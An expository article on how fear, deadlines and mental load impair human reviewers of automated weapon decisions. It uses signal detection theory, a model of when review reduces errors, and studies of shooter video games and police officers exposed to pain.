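# How fear and time pressure degrade human judgment in human-in-the-loop oversight

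## Human review of lethal decisions and how its errors are measured

In human review of an automated weapon, a person approves an attack that a machine has selected, or has the chance to stop it. Courts and welfare agencies use similar review when an official checks a computer's recommendation before acting on it. In each case the person is called the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation is called an override.

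The usual reason for adding a reviewer is to catch the machine's errors, but a reviewer in combat may be frightened or have only seconds to answer. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that these conditions badly distort human judgment. If he is right, the reviewer will add errors as well as remove them. How well do people make lethal decisions when they are afraid or hurried, and when does review still leave fewer errors than the machine would have made alone?

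### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives widely used versions of both definitions for robotic weapons, along with a category of "out of the loop" weapons that need no human input.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience in air and missile defence, describes two modes of the US Army's Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop because the system will not fire without their authorisation. Automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, where the system fires unless they halt the engagement.

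Militaries put people on the loop mostly because time is short. The US Navy's Phalanx gun shoots at missiles seconds from impact. NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, describes this class of weapon as built to respond faster than people can react. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015), from the think tank CNAS, counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defences against attacks that come too fast for a person to respond.

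A weapon's label does not always match how it is used. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the case to show that military procedure, as well as engineering, determines how autonomous a weapon is. The mismatch is more worrying when humans have less control than the label implies. In Hawley's experience, officials accept little more than "a warm body" at the control station as "positive human control", and an inadequately trained crew leaves the system fully automated in practice.

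Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, although officials often say it does. The governing Pentagon directive, 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. US policy is stricter for nuclear weapons, where it bars AI from removing the human in the loop, as DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop*.

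### Fear, deadlines and mental load

In discussions of human performance in combat and policing, "stress" often covers three conditions: fear of personal harm, a short deadline, and heavy mental load, which means having to hold or process many things at once. These can occur separately. A drone operator far from the battlefield may have a deadline and a crowded screen but no reason to fear for their own life, while a sentry may be terrified but have plenty of time. The distinction matters for design because a longer deadline doesn't help a reviewer whose problem is an overloaded screen.

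*Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007) builds on earlier work on anxiety to set out attentional control theory, one account of how fear affects attention. The theory distinguishes a goal-directed attentional system, which follows a person's aims, knowledge and expectations, from a stimulus-driven system, which responds to whatever is conspicuous. According to the theory, anxiety shifts the balance towards the stimulus-driven system. This makes sense, because a person under threat who concentrates hard on one spot may miss danger elsewhere.

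The theory predicts the most harm to inhibition, the ability to hold back a dominant response or ignore a distraction, and to shifting, the ability to move attention between tasks. A reviewer needs inhibition to avoid approving an attack by reflex, and shifting to compare a radar track with a radio report.

Eysenck and colleagues distinguish effectiveness, the quality of performance, from efficiency, which is quality relative to the effort spent. An anxious person can often keep up quality by trying harder, but quality falls when they have no mental resources to spare. By that reasoning, a frightened reviewer might do as well as a calm one on a simple task but worse when following several tracks.

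The theory should be applied to weapons with caution because it mainly concerns short laboratory tasks and ordinary differences in anxiety, which are very different from combat. It also makes an exception for tasks that themselves involve threatening things. *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses* (2019) describes police officers who looked more at an opponent's gun or face under high stress, and classes these as irrelevant to the task. That is reasonable when the task is to aim, but the gun is relevant when the task is to decide whether the person is armed.

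Fear may also change what people think they see. In a model by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, summarised in *Acute psychological stress does not influence joint position reproduction performance* (2025), anxiety leads people to interpret ambiguous things as threatening. Someone might then mistake a phone for a pistol, or an airliner for a bomber.

Laboratory findings on fear are mixed. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, report an experiment in which people had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Under threat of electric shock, they less often responded when they should have held back. *Stress-Activity Mapping* (2019) describes another shock experiment, in which people tended to answer before they had looked at all the alternatives. These results may well be compatible because the tasks differ. Fear could help a person withhold a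 simple response but impair a search through several options, which is closer to much of a reviewer's work.

A deadline limits how much evidence a person can take in before deciding whether to shoot. Harman and colleagues describe the drift diffusion model, in which a person takes in evidence for and against shooting moment by moment and decides when the total reaches a threshold. The person can answer sooner by lowering the threshold, but the decision then rests on less evidence and is more likely to be wrong (the speed-accuracy trade-off). Someone who gathers evidence slowly and has a low threshold can make much the same choices as someone who gathers it quickly and has a higher threshold, so a record of final decisions may not be enough to identify the cause of an error.

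Heavy mental load takes up limited attention that the decision needs. Harman and colleagues cite experiments in which people with a high load on working memory (the short-term store for information in use) were more likely to shoot unarmed targets. Load can also change abruptly. An Army general described the Patriot operator's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

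A reviewer bored by months of watching a machine be right may start accepting its output without adequate checking. This tendency is called automation bias, and researchers have studied it in experiments where people review machine recommendations. It can affect even a calm reviewer with plenty of time.

Worry takes up working memory, so fear adds to mental load, and a deadline can make people anxious. A study that finds worse decisions "under stress" may therefore not show which of these conditions caused them.

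### Hits, misses and false alarms

Much of the evidence on fear and time pressure comes from people deciding whether to shoot with no machine involved. Psychologists score these decisions with signal detection theory. Acting against a real threat is a hit, and failing to act against one is a miss. Treating a harmless person or object as a threat, for example by shooting an unarmed person, is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real threats that people act against, the miss rate is the share they don't, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases they treat as threats.

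A "hit" in this sense describes the decision to shoot, not whether the bullet lands. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which perceived pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% but only slightly raised the likelihood of decision errors. Only the result on decision errors applies directly to a reviewer who presses a button, since the reviewer does not aim.

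False-alarm rates on their own are hard to interpret. A person can shoot more unarmed people because they have become worse at telling a phone from a gun, or because they have become readier to shoot at anything doubtful. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas for separating the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

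The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1.

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well a person tells threats from non-threats, regardless of the person's readiness to shoot. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell them apart. The criterion, or c, measures how much evidence of a threat the person requires before shooting. A c of zero means the person favors neither shooting nor holding fire. A lower c means the person is more ready to shoot, which produces more hits but also more false alarms.

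Suppose an officer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 shoots 84% of armed targets and 16% of unarmed ones. When the officer is frightened, the false-alarm rate rises to 31%. If the hit rate has also risen, to 93%, then d′ is still 2 and c has dropped to −0.5, so the officer distinguishes armed from unarmed targets as well as before but shoots on weaker evidence. If the hit rate has instead fallen to 69%, then c is still 0 and d′ has dropped to 1, so the officer has become worse at distinguishing the targets, although the false-alarm rate is the same 31%.

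A loss of sensitivity (d′) and a change of criterion (c) need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change of criterion, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. Similarly, a clearer picture might help an officer whose d′ has fallen, while one whose c has fallen may need different instructions or more protection. A change of criterion is also not always a mistake. Jurors require more evidence to convict when the penalty is severe, and most people would want them to.

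The calculation of c cannot separate altered perception from altered willingness to shoot. If fear makes every object look somewhat more threatening, c falls just as it would if the person had chosen to shoot on less evidence. The d′ formula also assumes that the evidence from threats and from non-threats follows normal curves of equal spread, which an experimenter cannot check from yes-or-no answers alone. If nobody in a small study shoots an unarmed target, the false-alarm rate is zero and its z-score is infinite, so researchers have to substitute a small positive rate.

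### When review reduces errors

Adding a machine changes the question from how often the person is right to whether the person improves on the machine. Assume that each decision has two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong one makes it right, and that all errors count equally. Let e be the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The gain from review is the share of decisions the reviewer corrects minus the share the reviewer spoils:

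gain = e·h − (1 − e)·f

The table applies the formula to 1,000 decisions.

| Machine's error rate (e) | Errors caught (h) | Correct decisions overturned (f) | Corrected per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 60 | 45 | +0.015 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60 | 90 | −0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 49 | −0.037 |

In the first row, the reviewer reduces the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. In the second, the reviewer catches just as many errors but wrongly overturns 10% of the machine's correct decisions instead of 5%, so the error rate rises to 13%. The third row pairs the original reviewer with a better machine. With few errors to catch and many more correct decisions to wrongly overturn, the reviewer raises the error rate from 2% to 5.7%.

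Rearranging the formula shows that review helps only if h/f exceeds (1 − e)/e. With a machine that errs 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. With a machine that errs 2% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely, and the reviewer in the third row is only 12 times as likely.

The reviewer of a better machine must therefore be more skilled, or at least much more reluctant to override it. Signal detection theory can also describe the reviewer, with the machine's errors as the signal. Under its usual assumptions, the reviewer in the third row could produce a gain without becoming more sensitive, by overriding only on very strong evidence. But the best such policy would catch about 14% of the machine's errors and correct a net 1.4 decisions per 1,000. A reviewer who never overrides, like Hawley's warm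 body, has an h and an f of zero and adds nothing.

Deadlines affect the two loop arrangements differently. Suppose a machine recommends attacks, is wrong about 10% of them, and the reviewer runs out of time on every one. With the human on the loop, all the attacks go ahead and the gain is zero. With the human in the loop, none go ahead, which prevents the 10% that were mistaken but also the 90% that were justified, so the gain is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80.

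### When errors have different costs

That last figure will strike many readers as wrong, because it treats a missed threat and a dead bystander as equally bad. To drop the assumption, let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. When the reviewer's only power is to block attacks, each correction prevents a false alarm and each spoiled decision creates a miss. The value of review becomes:

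e·h·A − (1 − e)·f·M

Review helps only if h/f exceeds (1 − e)/e multiplied by M/A, where e is the share of recommended attacks that are mistaken. In the earlier example, review did harm when the machine erred 2% of the time. If attacking a harmless target is five times as bad as missing a real one, the same reviewer does some good, with a net value of 0.06 − 0.049, or +0.011 in units of one miss. For a ship with a missile seconds away, a miss may be the worse error. If a miss is five times as bad as a mistaken attack and the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the net value is −0.165 in units of one mistaken attack, even though the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil.

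If the machine can also recommend holding fire, those recommendations need a separate calculation. Overriding one leads to an attack, so a correct override prevents a miss and a mistaken one creates a false alarm. If fear lowers a reviewer's criterion for shooting, the reviewer will approve recommended attacks more readily, stopping fewer mistaken attacks and fewer justified ones. The reviewer will also override recommendations to hold fire more often, and some of those overrides will kill people whom the machine had correctly identified as harmless.

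## Video-game shooting experiments: deadlines, errors and race

Much of the laboratory evidence on hurried decisions to shoot comes from a video game called the first-person shooter task. The player sees a man holding an object and has less than a second to decide whether to shoot him. Nothing threatens the player and no machine makes a recommendation, so the game mostly tests how a short deadline affects a person's own judgment. Researchers can use the hits and false alarms to work out whether hurried players get worse at telling armed men from unarmed men (lower sensitivity) or become more willing to shoot (a lower criterion).

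Most of the experiments are about race. The psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues developed the game after New York police officers shot dead Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man, in 1999. Players can see a target's race at once, but it has no bearing on the right answer, so the experiments also test whether this kind of feature affects a hurried decision, which is a concern for any reviewer looking at a screen.

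### How the game works

Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) recruited 20 young men, 10 Black and 10 White, to pose for the video game in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*. Each man appears four times, twice with a gun and twice with a harmless object such as a wallet, camera or phone. The backgrounds are photographs of ordinary places, including parks, hotel entrances and train stations.

Each of the 80 trials begins with one to four empty scenes, each shown for half a second to a second. A man then appears in the last scene. The player cannot predict when he will appear, because the number and length of the empty scenes vary. The player presses one button to shoot and another to hold fire, using a different hand for each. After each trial the player sees whether the answer was right and how many points they have.

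A player earns 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. The player loses 20 points for shooting an unarmed man, 40 for failing to shoot an armed one and, in the original version, 10 for answering too late. Correll and colleagues chose these values to roughly imitate a police officer's position, in which killing an innocent person is a terrible mistake but overlooking a gun can be fatal to the officer.

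The points favour shooting. Half the men are armed, so a player who always shoots loses an average of 5 points per trial, while one who never shoots loses 17.5. If p is the chance that a particular man is armed, shooting him earns an average of 10p − 20(1 − p) points and not shooting earns 5(1 − p) − 40p, which are equal when p is one third. A player who wants the highest score should therefore shoot whenever the chance of a gun is above one in three, even if the object is more likely to be a phone.

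Some readiness to shoot is therefore good strategy in this game, not a sign of panic. But the scoring gives players no reason to treat Black and White men differently, since half of each group is armed.

### The effect of a shorter deadline

In the first study, 40 undergraduates had 850 milliseconds (ms) to answer. In the second, 39 different undergraduates had 630 ms, not counting five whom the researchers excluded for running out of time too often. The table gives the average errors, along with the sensitivity and criterion that Correll and colleagues calculated.

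| Study and deadline | Race of target | Misses per 20 armed targets | False alarms per 20 unarmed targets | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 850 ms | White | 0.70 | 1.23 | 3.28 | −0.09 |
| Study 1, 850 ms | Black | 0.40 | 1.45 | 3.30 | −0.17 |
| Study 2, 630 ms | White | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.47 | 0.03 |
| Study 2, 630 ms | Black | 1.48 | 3.29 | 2.48 | −0.24 |

Players with the shorter deadline made errors on about one trial in eight, compared with one in twenty in the first study. They shot unarmed men more often and also failed more often to shoot armed ones. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell guns from phones, was lower by about 0.8 for both races. The criterion, which measures readiness to shoot, stayed close to −0.1 when averaged over the two races.

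The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline, because Correll and colleagues also used different players, raised the penalty for a late answer from 10 points to 50, and paid players a cent for each point. Some of the extra errors may come from players rushing to avoid the larger penalty.

The deadline also changed how racial bias appeared. With 850 ms to respond, players shot armed Black men about 10 ms faster than armed White men, and took about 11 ms longer to hold fire on unarmed Black men than on unarmed White men. With 630 ms, these differences in speed disappeared and race affected the errors instead. Players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men, and failed to shoot armed White men more often than armed Black men.

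The result for unarmed men depends on which pictures the analysis includes. Six pictures misled players so often at the shorter deadline that the main analysis excluded them. In one of them, more than 90% of players shot an unarmed Black man. Four of the others showed unarmed White men, so excluding those four lowered the number of false alarms for White targets. When Correll and colleagues analysed all the pictures, the racial difference in false alarms was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in misses was.

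### A worked example of sensitivity and criterion

The average errors in Study 2 are enough for a rough calculation of d′ and c. Players failed to shoot 2.46 of every 20 armed White men, which is a hit rate of 0.877, and shot 2.40 of every 20 unarmed ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.12. Putting these into the formulas gives:

d′ = z(0.877) − z(0.12) = 1.16 + 1.18 ≈ 2.3

c = −½(1.16 − 1.18) ≈ 0.01

For Black men the hit rate was 0.926 and the false-alarm rate 0.165, so:

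d′ = z(0.926) − z(0.165) = 1.45 + 0.98 ≈ 2.4

c = −½(1.45 − 0.98) ≈ −0.24

This calculation is only an illustration. Correll and colleagues instead calculated d′ and c for each player and then averaged them, which gave the slightly different figures in the table. Both methods lead to the conclusion that players could tell armed from unarmed men equally well whatever the men's race, but required less evidence of a gun before shooting a Black man.

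With a d′ of 2.4, the criterion that earns the most points in this game is about −0.29, so the lower criterion players used for Black men was closer to the best strategy than the one they used for White men. Players were still biased, because they gave White men a benefit of the doubt that they did not give Black men, although the odds and the points were the same for both.

Players barely took in the people they were shooting. In a memory test after Study 2, they recognised the men's faces no better than chance.

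### Who the 2002 players were

The first three of the 2002 paper's four studies used students, and the fourth used adults whom the researchers approached at bus stations, malls and food courts in Denver. Heller describes the participants as police officers, an easy mistake to make given the paper's title.

In Study 3, the bias was stronger among students who thought that American culture stereotypes Black people as violent, but it was not clearly related to the students' own prejudice. In Study 4, Black and White adults showed about the same bias. Correll and colleagues concluded that knowing a stereotype may be enough to affect the decision. Their results don't show how police officers would perform, because officers have practised such decisions and the players had not.

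### Officers compared with civilians

Five years later, in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, the research group (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) tested 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states attending a training seminar, and 127 civilians at Denver motor-vehicle offices. Participants had 850 ms for each answer.

Officers were faster than civilians and better at telling armed targets from unarmed ones, with a sensitivity score (d′) of about 3.5 against 3.2. All three groups showed racial bias in speed. They shot armed Black men 8 to 12 ms faster than armed White men, and took 13 to 16 ms longer to hold fire on unarmed Black men than on unarmed White men.

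Civilians set a lower criterion for Black men than for White men (−0.09 against −0.03), while officers from other states set it at about 0.01 for both. Denver officers fell between the two groups, with −0.03 for Black men and 0.01 for White men, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Correll and colleagues concluded that race slowed some of the officers' answers without affecting their final decisions. That conclusion is stronger than the first experiment can support, because the racial gap did not differ significantly among the three groups.

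A second experiment supports it somewhat better. With a deadline of 630 ms, 31 Denver officers again showed no significant racial difference in criterion. The 45 civilians did, with a criterion of −0.30 for Black men and −0.19 for White men.

Across the two experiments, both officers and civilians did much worse with less time. Both d′ and the criterion were lower at the shorter deadline, where d′ was 2.27 for officers and 1.43 for civilians, and the criterion was −0.10 for officers and −0.24 for civilians. Converting these averages back into rates suggests that officers shot about 4% of unarmed men at the longer deadline and 15% at the shorter one, while civilians shot about 6% and 32%.

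If only sensitivity had changed between the experiments, the false-alarm rates at the shorter deadline would have been about 13% for officers and 26% for civilians. These figures are rough because different people took part in each experiment. They suggest that most of the additional false alarms came from a poorer ability to tell guns from other objects, and a smaller share from greater readiness to shoot, which is the only part a warning to be careful would address.

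These figures all exclude trials in which people failed to answer in time. With a 630 ms deadline, people answered too late on 17% of trials, slightly more often than they answered wrongly. A reviewer's late answer still has consequences, which depend on whether the reviewer is in the loop or on the loop.

Other studies of police have been less reassuring. Correll and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ashby Plant and Michelle Peruche in which 50 Florida officers' errors were racially biased at first, but the bias disappeared during the session. PBS reported that officers also showed bias when Black men in the game had guns more often than White men did, and when the officers belonged to special units that regularly dealt with minority gang members. Experience may therefore reduce bias or strengthen it, depending on what people learn to expect from it.

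### Practice and mental load

Officers may differ from civilians for reasons other than practice, such as who chooses to join the police. To test the effect of practice directly, Correll and colleagues had 58 students play the game twice in one day and twice more 48 hours later.

In the first game of each day, the students set a lower criterion for shooting Black men. By the second game, this difference disappeared and their sensitivity improved, but neither gain lasted until the second day. Practice did not reduce the racial difference in speed. The paper also mentions 39 police recruits who showed bias in both speed and criterion before any weapons training, which fits the idea that officers learn to control the bias on the job or in training.

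One explanation is that practice makes the right response automatic. Another is that practised players learn to concentrate on the object in the man's hand, which takes effort every time. This matters for a reviewer with a crowded screen, because an automatic skill should survive distraction while an effortful one may not.

Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020), in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, tested this by giving players a second task. They analysed results from 122 students, of whom 54 had practised for 116 trials and 68 were novices with only a short warm-up. Everyone then played with a 630 ms deadline while a voice read out single digits. Under low load, players ignored the digits. Under medium load, they said whether each digit was above or below five. Under high load, they compared each digit with the previous one, so they had to remember a number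 while deciding whether to shoot.

| Group and load | d′, Black targets | d′, White targets | c, Black targets | c, White targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, low load | 2.75 | 2.30 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Novices, high load | 2.10 | 1.43 | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| Practised, low load | 2.61 | 2.52 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Practised, high load | 2.15 | 1.96 | −0.06 | 0.17 |

Under low load, practised players used almost the same criterion for both races, while novices' criteria differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Under high load, the practised players had a gap of 0.23, not significantly different from the novices' gap. The second task removed the reduction in racial bias that came with practice, which suggests the reduction depended on effort.

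Load also reduced sensitivity in both groups. Between low and high load, the share of armed men that novices shot fell from about 86% to 76%, and the share of unarmed men they shot rose from about 19% to 27%. Practised players' sensitivity fell less, and the share of unarmed men they shot rose from about 17% to 21%. Load had no significant overall effect on the criterion. This comparison used the same people in every condition, which the two deadline comparisons did not, so it is better evidence that an overloaded person mainly loses the ability to tell threats from non-threats.

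Most of the loss in sensitivity came from having any second task, even one as simple as answering a question about each digit. Sensitivity fell sharply between low and medium load but hardly changed between medium and high.

Singh and colleagues suggest that fear and fatigue could cancel the benefits of police training in the same way, since both can take up mental resources, but their experiment tested neither. Each player completed only about 12 trials for each combination of load, race and object, so the individual averages in the table are less certain than the overall pattern.

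### Payne's weapon-identification experiments

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Keith Payne studied the same problem without asking participants to decide whether to shoot. They saw a Black or White face and, a fifth of a second later, a gun or a hand tool, and had only to say which object it was. When they could take their time, the race of the face mainly affected how fast they answered. When Payne made them answer quickly, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a White face.

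Payne divided the responses into two parts, control and automatic bias. Control is the ability to answer according to the object, calculated as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Automatic bias is the tendency to answer "gun" when control fails, calculated as the false-alarm rate divided by one minus control. If someone answers "gun" for 80% of guns and 30% of tools, control is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Automatic bias is 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so this person answers "gun" 60% of the time when control fails.

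The deadline reduced people's control over their answers but left their automatic bias about the same. On this account, hurried people give more biased answers because they are less able to keep their existing bias in check, not because they become more prejudiced.

Singh and colleagues applied both Payne's measures and those of signal detection theory to their own data and found that the corresponding estimates correlated above 0.89. However, Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) report in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat* that previous research often finds a poor match between people's results on the weapon-identification task and on the shooter game. A person's score on either task is therefore a doubtful guide to how that person would behave elsewhere.

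### How evidence builds up to a decision

Signal detection theory treats each decision as if the player took a single look at the scene. It uses only the player's final choices, so it cannot explain why racial bias appears in response times at one deadline and in errors at another. The drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, can explain this because it also uses response times.

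The model represents the player's evidence as a point that starts somewhere between an upper threshold for "shoot" and a lower one for "don't shoot". The evidence is noisy, so the point wanders, but a gun tends to push it up and a phone down. The average speed of this movement is the drift rate. The model adds a fixed time for seeing the picture and pressing the button.

Moving the thresholds closer together gives faster answers but more errors. When the point starts halfway between the thresholds, and with the usual scaling of the noise, the chance of an error is:

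1 / (1 + exp(a·v))

Here a is the distance between the thresholds and v is the strength of the drift towards the correct answer.

*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) fitted the model to four sets of results from 318 White students in total. The average distance between thresholds was 1.36 with a deadline of 850 ms, 1.10 with 750 ms, and about 1.0 in the two studies with 630 ms. Players with less time decided on less evidence, as the speed-accuracy trade-off predicts.

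Players also gathered weaker evidence at shorter deadlines. The drift rate was lower for both guns and harmless objects, by about 0.9 on average. In an example with an assumed drift rate of 2.5 and thresholds 1.36 apart, the player errs about 3% of the time. Moving the thresholds to 1.04 apart, the distance in one of the 630 ms studies, raises the error rate to about 7%. If the drift rate also falls to 1.6, the error rate reaches 16%. In this example the weaker evidence raises the error rate more than the closer thresholds do, and a reviewer who tried to be more careful could not fully compensate for it before the deadline.

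The model also accounts for the change in how racial bias appears. Pleskac and colleagues found that race affected the drift rate: players treated a gun as stronger evidence for shooting when a Black man held it than when a White man did. When the thresholds are far apart, stronger evidence mostly speeds up the correct answer. When they are close together, it also affects which threshold the player reaches first.

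Pleskac and colleagues found no support for the alternative theory that players are "trigger-happy" towards Black men, meaning that they start closer to the "shoot" threshold before examining the object. Players started closer to "shoot", as the points scheme encourages, but no closer for Black men. If anything, players required slightly more evidence before making either decision about a Black man, perhaps because they were trying to avoid bias.

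Race affected the evidence from guns in two of the four sets of results, from harmless objects in another, and from both in the largest. In the first set, players shot fewer unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. When the researchers combined the results, the effect was clearly different from zero for guns but not for harmless objects. The model therefore supports the idea that people are quicker to see a gun as a threat when a Black man is holding it better than the idea that they mistake his phone for a gun.

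One of these experiments also shows a weakness in the signal detection scores. Pleskac and colleagues blurred the object in half the pictures, which should make guns harder to tell from phones and so reduce d′. Misses rose from 9% to 13%, but false alarms fell from 12% to 10%. The signal detection analysis therefore showed a higher criterion (c), as if players had become more cautious, and no clear loss of sensitivity. In the diffusion model, the change came mainly from weaker evidence when the object was a gun. A change in c can thus result from a poorer picture, and someone who mistook it for a change in attitude would choose the wrong remedy.

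### Evidence from many studies, and conflicting results

In *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?*, Mekawi and Bresin (2015) combined 42 studies of racial bias in shooting tasks. Participants were faster to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, by 0.13 standard deviations, and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, by 0.11. They also had a lower threshold for shooting Black men, by 0.19 standard deviations. All three effects are small, and the last is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.37.

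*Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, Pacific Standard's report on the analysis, noted that the consistent effects were in speed and criterion. The combined results do not show a large, general tendency to shoot unarmed Black men in the game, although the false-alarm rate for Black men was higher in states with permissive gun laws.

A later series of experiments contradicts the usual account, drawn from American results, that shorter deadlines produce more bias in errors. In *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2022) preregistered their predictions and tested German police trainees and civilians with pictures of Arab and White men. With 630 ms to answer, 330 participants showed no bias in speed, errors or criterion. With 850 ms, a further 290 showed bias in all three, as did 191 civilians in an online repetition.

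The German police also did about as well as the civilians, so the advantage that Correll and colleagues found among American officers may depend on the officers' experience. Fewer than half of the police in the first German experiment had on-the-job experience. The target group could also matter, since a German stereotype of Arabs may not affect decisions in the same way as an American stereotype of Black people.

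*Hands up, don't shoot* (2018), a master's thesis from Auburn University, found that time pressure had no significant effect on its main measure, how often people shot. This only appears to contradict evidence that time pressure worsens decisions, because people can shoot equally often while making more errors. If armed and unarmed men are equally common, someone who shoots 90% of the armed men and 10% of the unarmed men shoots half the time. So does someone who shoots 70% and 30%, but that person makes three times as many errors.

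The loss of sensitivity under pressure is better established than any particular effect on racial bias. It appears at the shorter deadline in both papers by Correll and colleagues, in Payne's experiments and in the drift rates of Pleskac and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues produced it with mental load. Researchers disagree more about how far the racial results apply to real shootings. Cesario (2021), in *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?*, questions using such experiments to draw conclusions about real shootings, and Johnson (2017), in *Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force*, objects that they leave out important features of police decisions.

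## Experiments that frighten police officers and soldiers

The players in Correll's video game risked only a low score. Police officers and soldiers may have to decide while someone is shooting at them, a danger no experimenter can ethically reproduce. Researchers instead use small amounts of pain, usually from plastic pellets or electric shocks, and compare the decisions people make when pain is possible with those they make when it isn't. In the better experiments, the same people do the same task under both conditions, which helps to separate the effects of fear from those of the deadline and the mental load.

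### The Dutch "shootback cannon"

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, tested 36 Dutch police officers with an average of almost 15 years' service. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a Tactical Science newsletter article about the experiment, each officer stood five metres from a large screen on which life-size suspects appeared suddenly from behind objects. Some suspects drew a gun and fired, while others showed empty hands and surrendered. The officer held a pistol that fired blanks and a laser beam, and had to shoot only the armed suspects.

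The "shootback cannon" was an air-powered device that pointed at the officer's legs and fired 15 mm plastic pellets in trials with an armed suspect. It hit each officer five to seven times. Every officer also did the test with the cannon switched off, after the researchers promised it would not fire. Each condition had 48 trials, and the order of the conditions varied between officers. With the cannon on, officers reported more anxiety and mental effort, and their hearts beat faster.

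| Measure | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot (false alarms) | 11.81% | 18.29% |
| Average time to shoot an armed suspect | 493 ms | 467 ms |
| Shots on target | 83.71% | 78.14% |
| Time spent looking at an armed suspect before a correct response | 394 ms | 372 ms |

The false-alarm rates in the table come from *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026), a review of eye-tracking research. Heller quotes the experimenters as writing that the errors "almost doubled" to nearly 20%, and that officers shot one in every five surrendering suspects. Both are exaggerations, since the rate rose by 55%, to about 18%. The same research group found a similar rise, from 9.74% to 16.51%, in a later experiment on training.

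Suppose a machine mistakenly recommends 100 attacks on harmless people, and a human reviewer approves them as often as the Dutch officers shot surrendering suspects. By a rough calculation, a calm reviewer would approve about 12 of the attacks and a frightened one about 18, so both would still stop most of them. But the officers made up their own minds, and a reviewer who already has a machine's recommendation to attack may judge less independently.

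The rise in false alarms could mean that fear lowered the officers' sensitivity (d′), their criterion (c) or both. Suppose they shot 95% of armed suspects with the cannon off. If they shot about 97% with it on, a lower criterion would explain all the extra false alarms. If they still shot 95%, d′ would have fallen by about 0.3. The difference between these two results is at most about one armed suspect shot per officer, so the error rates alone are weak evidence of which measure changed.

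The response times are more helpful because correct shots became about 5% faster, when they should have slowed if fear had mainly weakened the evidence that officers took in. Faster correct shots and more false alarms suggest that officers were readier to shoot, which is how Nieuwenhuys and colleagues interpreted the results.

### Shooting on expectation

Twenty of the 36 officers wore eye trackers to test whether frightened officers shot more surrendering suspects because they were looking in the wrong place. The cannon made no significant difference to where officers looked before a suspect appeared, how soon they looked at the suspect, or how long they looked at a surrendering one. With the cannon, officers looked at armed suspects for slightly less time, but they also shot them sooner.

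The mistaken shots were faster than the correct ones. Li and Cui report that officers took about 380 ms to shoot a surrendering suspect and about 461 ms to shoot an armed one, while Tactical Science puts the difference at about 100 ms. This suggests that officers had started to fire before they could use what they saw in the suspect's hands. If they had examined the hands and misread them, the mistaken shots should have taken at least as long as the correct ones. Many officers said that when the cannon was on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot.

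Mistaken shots were also faster with the cannon off, so officers seem to have sometimes fired on expectation even when calm, and fear apparently made them do so more often. In the drift diffusion model, this would correspond to starting closer to the "shoot" threshold before any evidence arrives. Pleskac and colleagues looked for the same pattern in decisions about Black men and did not find it, so fear and racial stereotypes may affect the decision in different ways.

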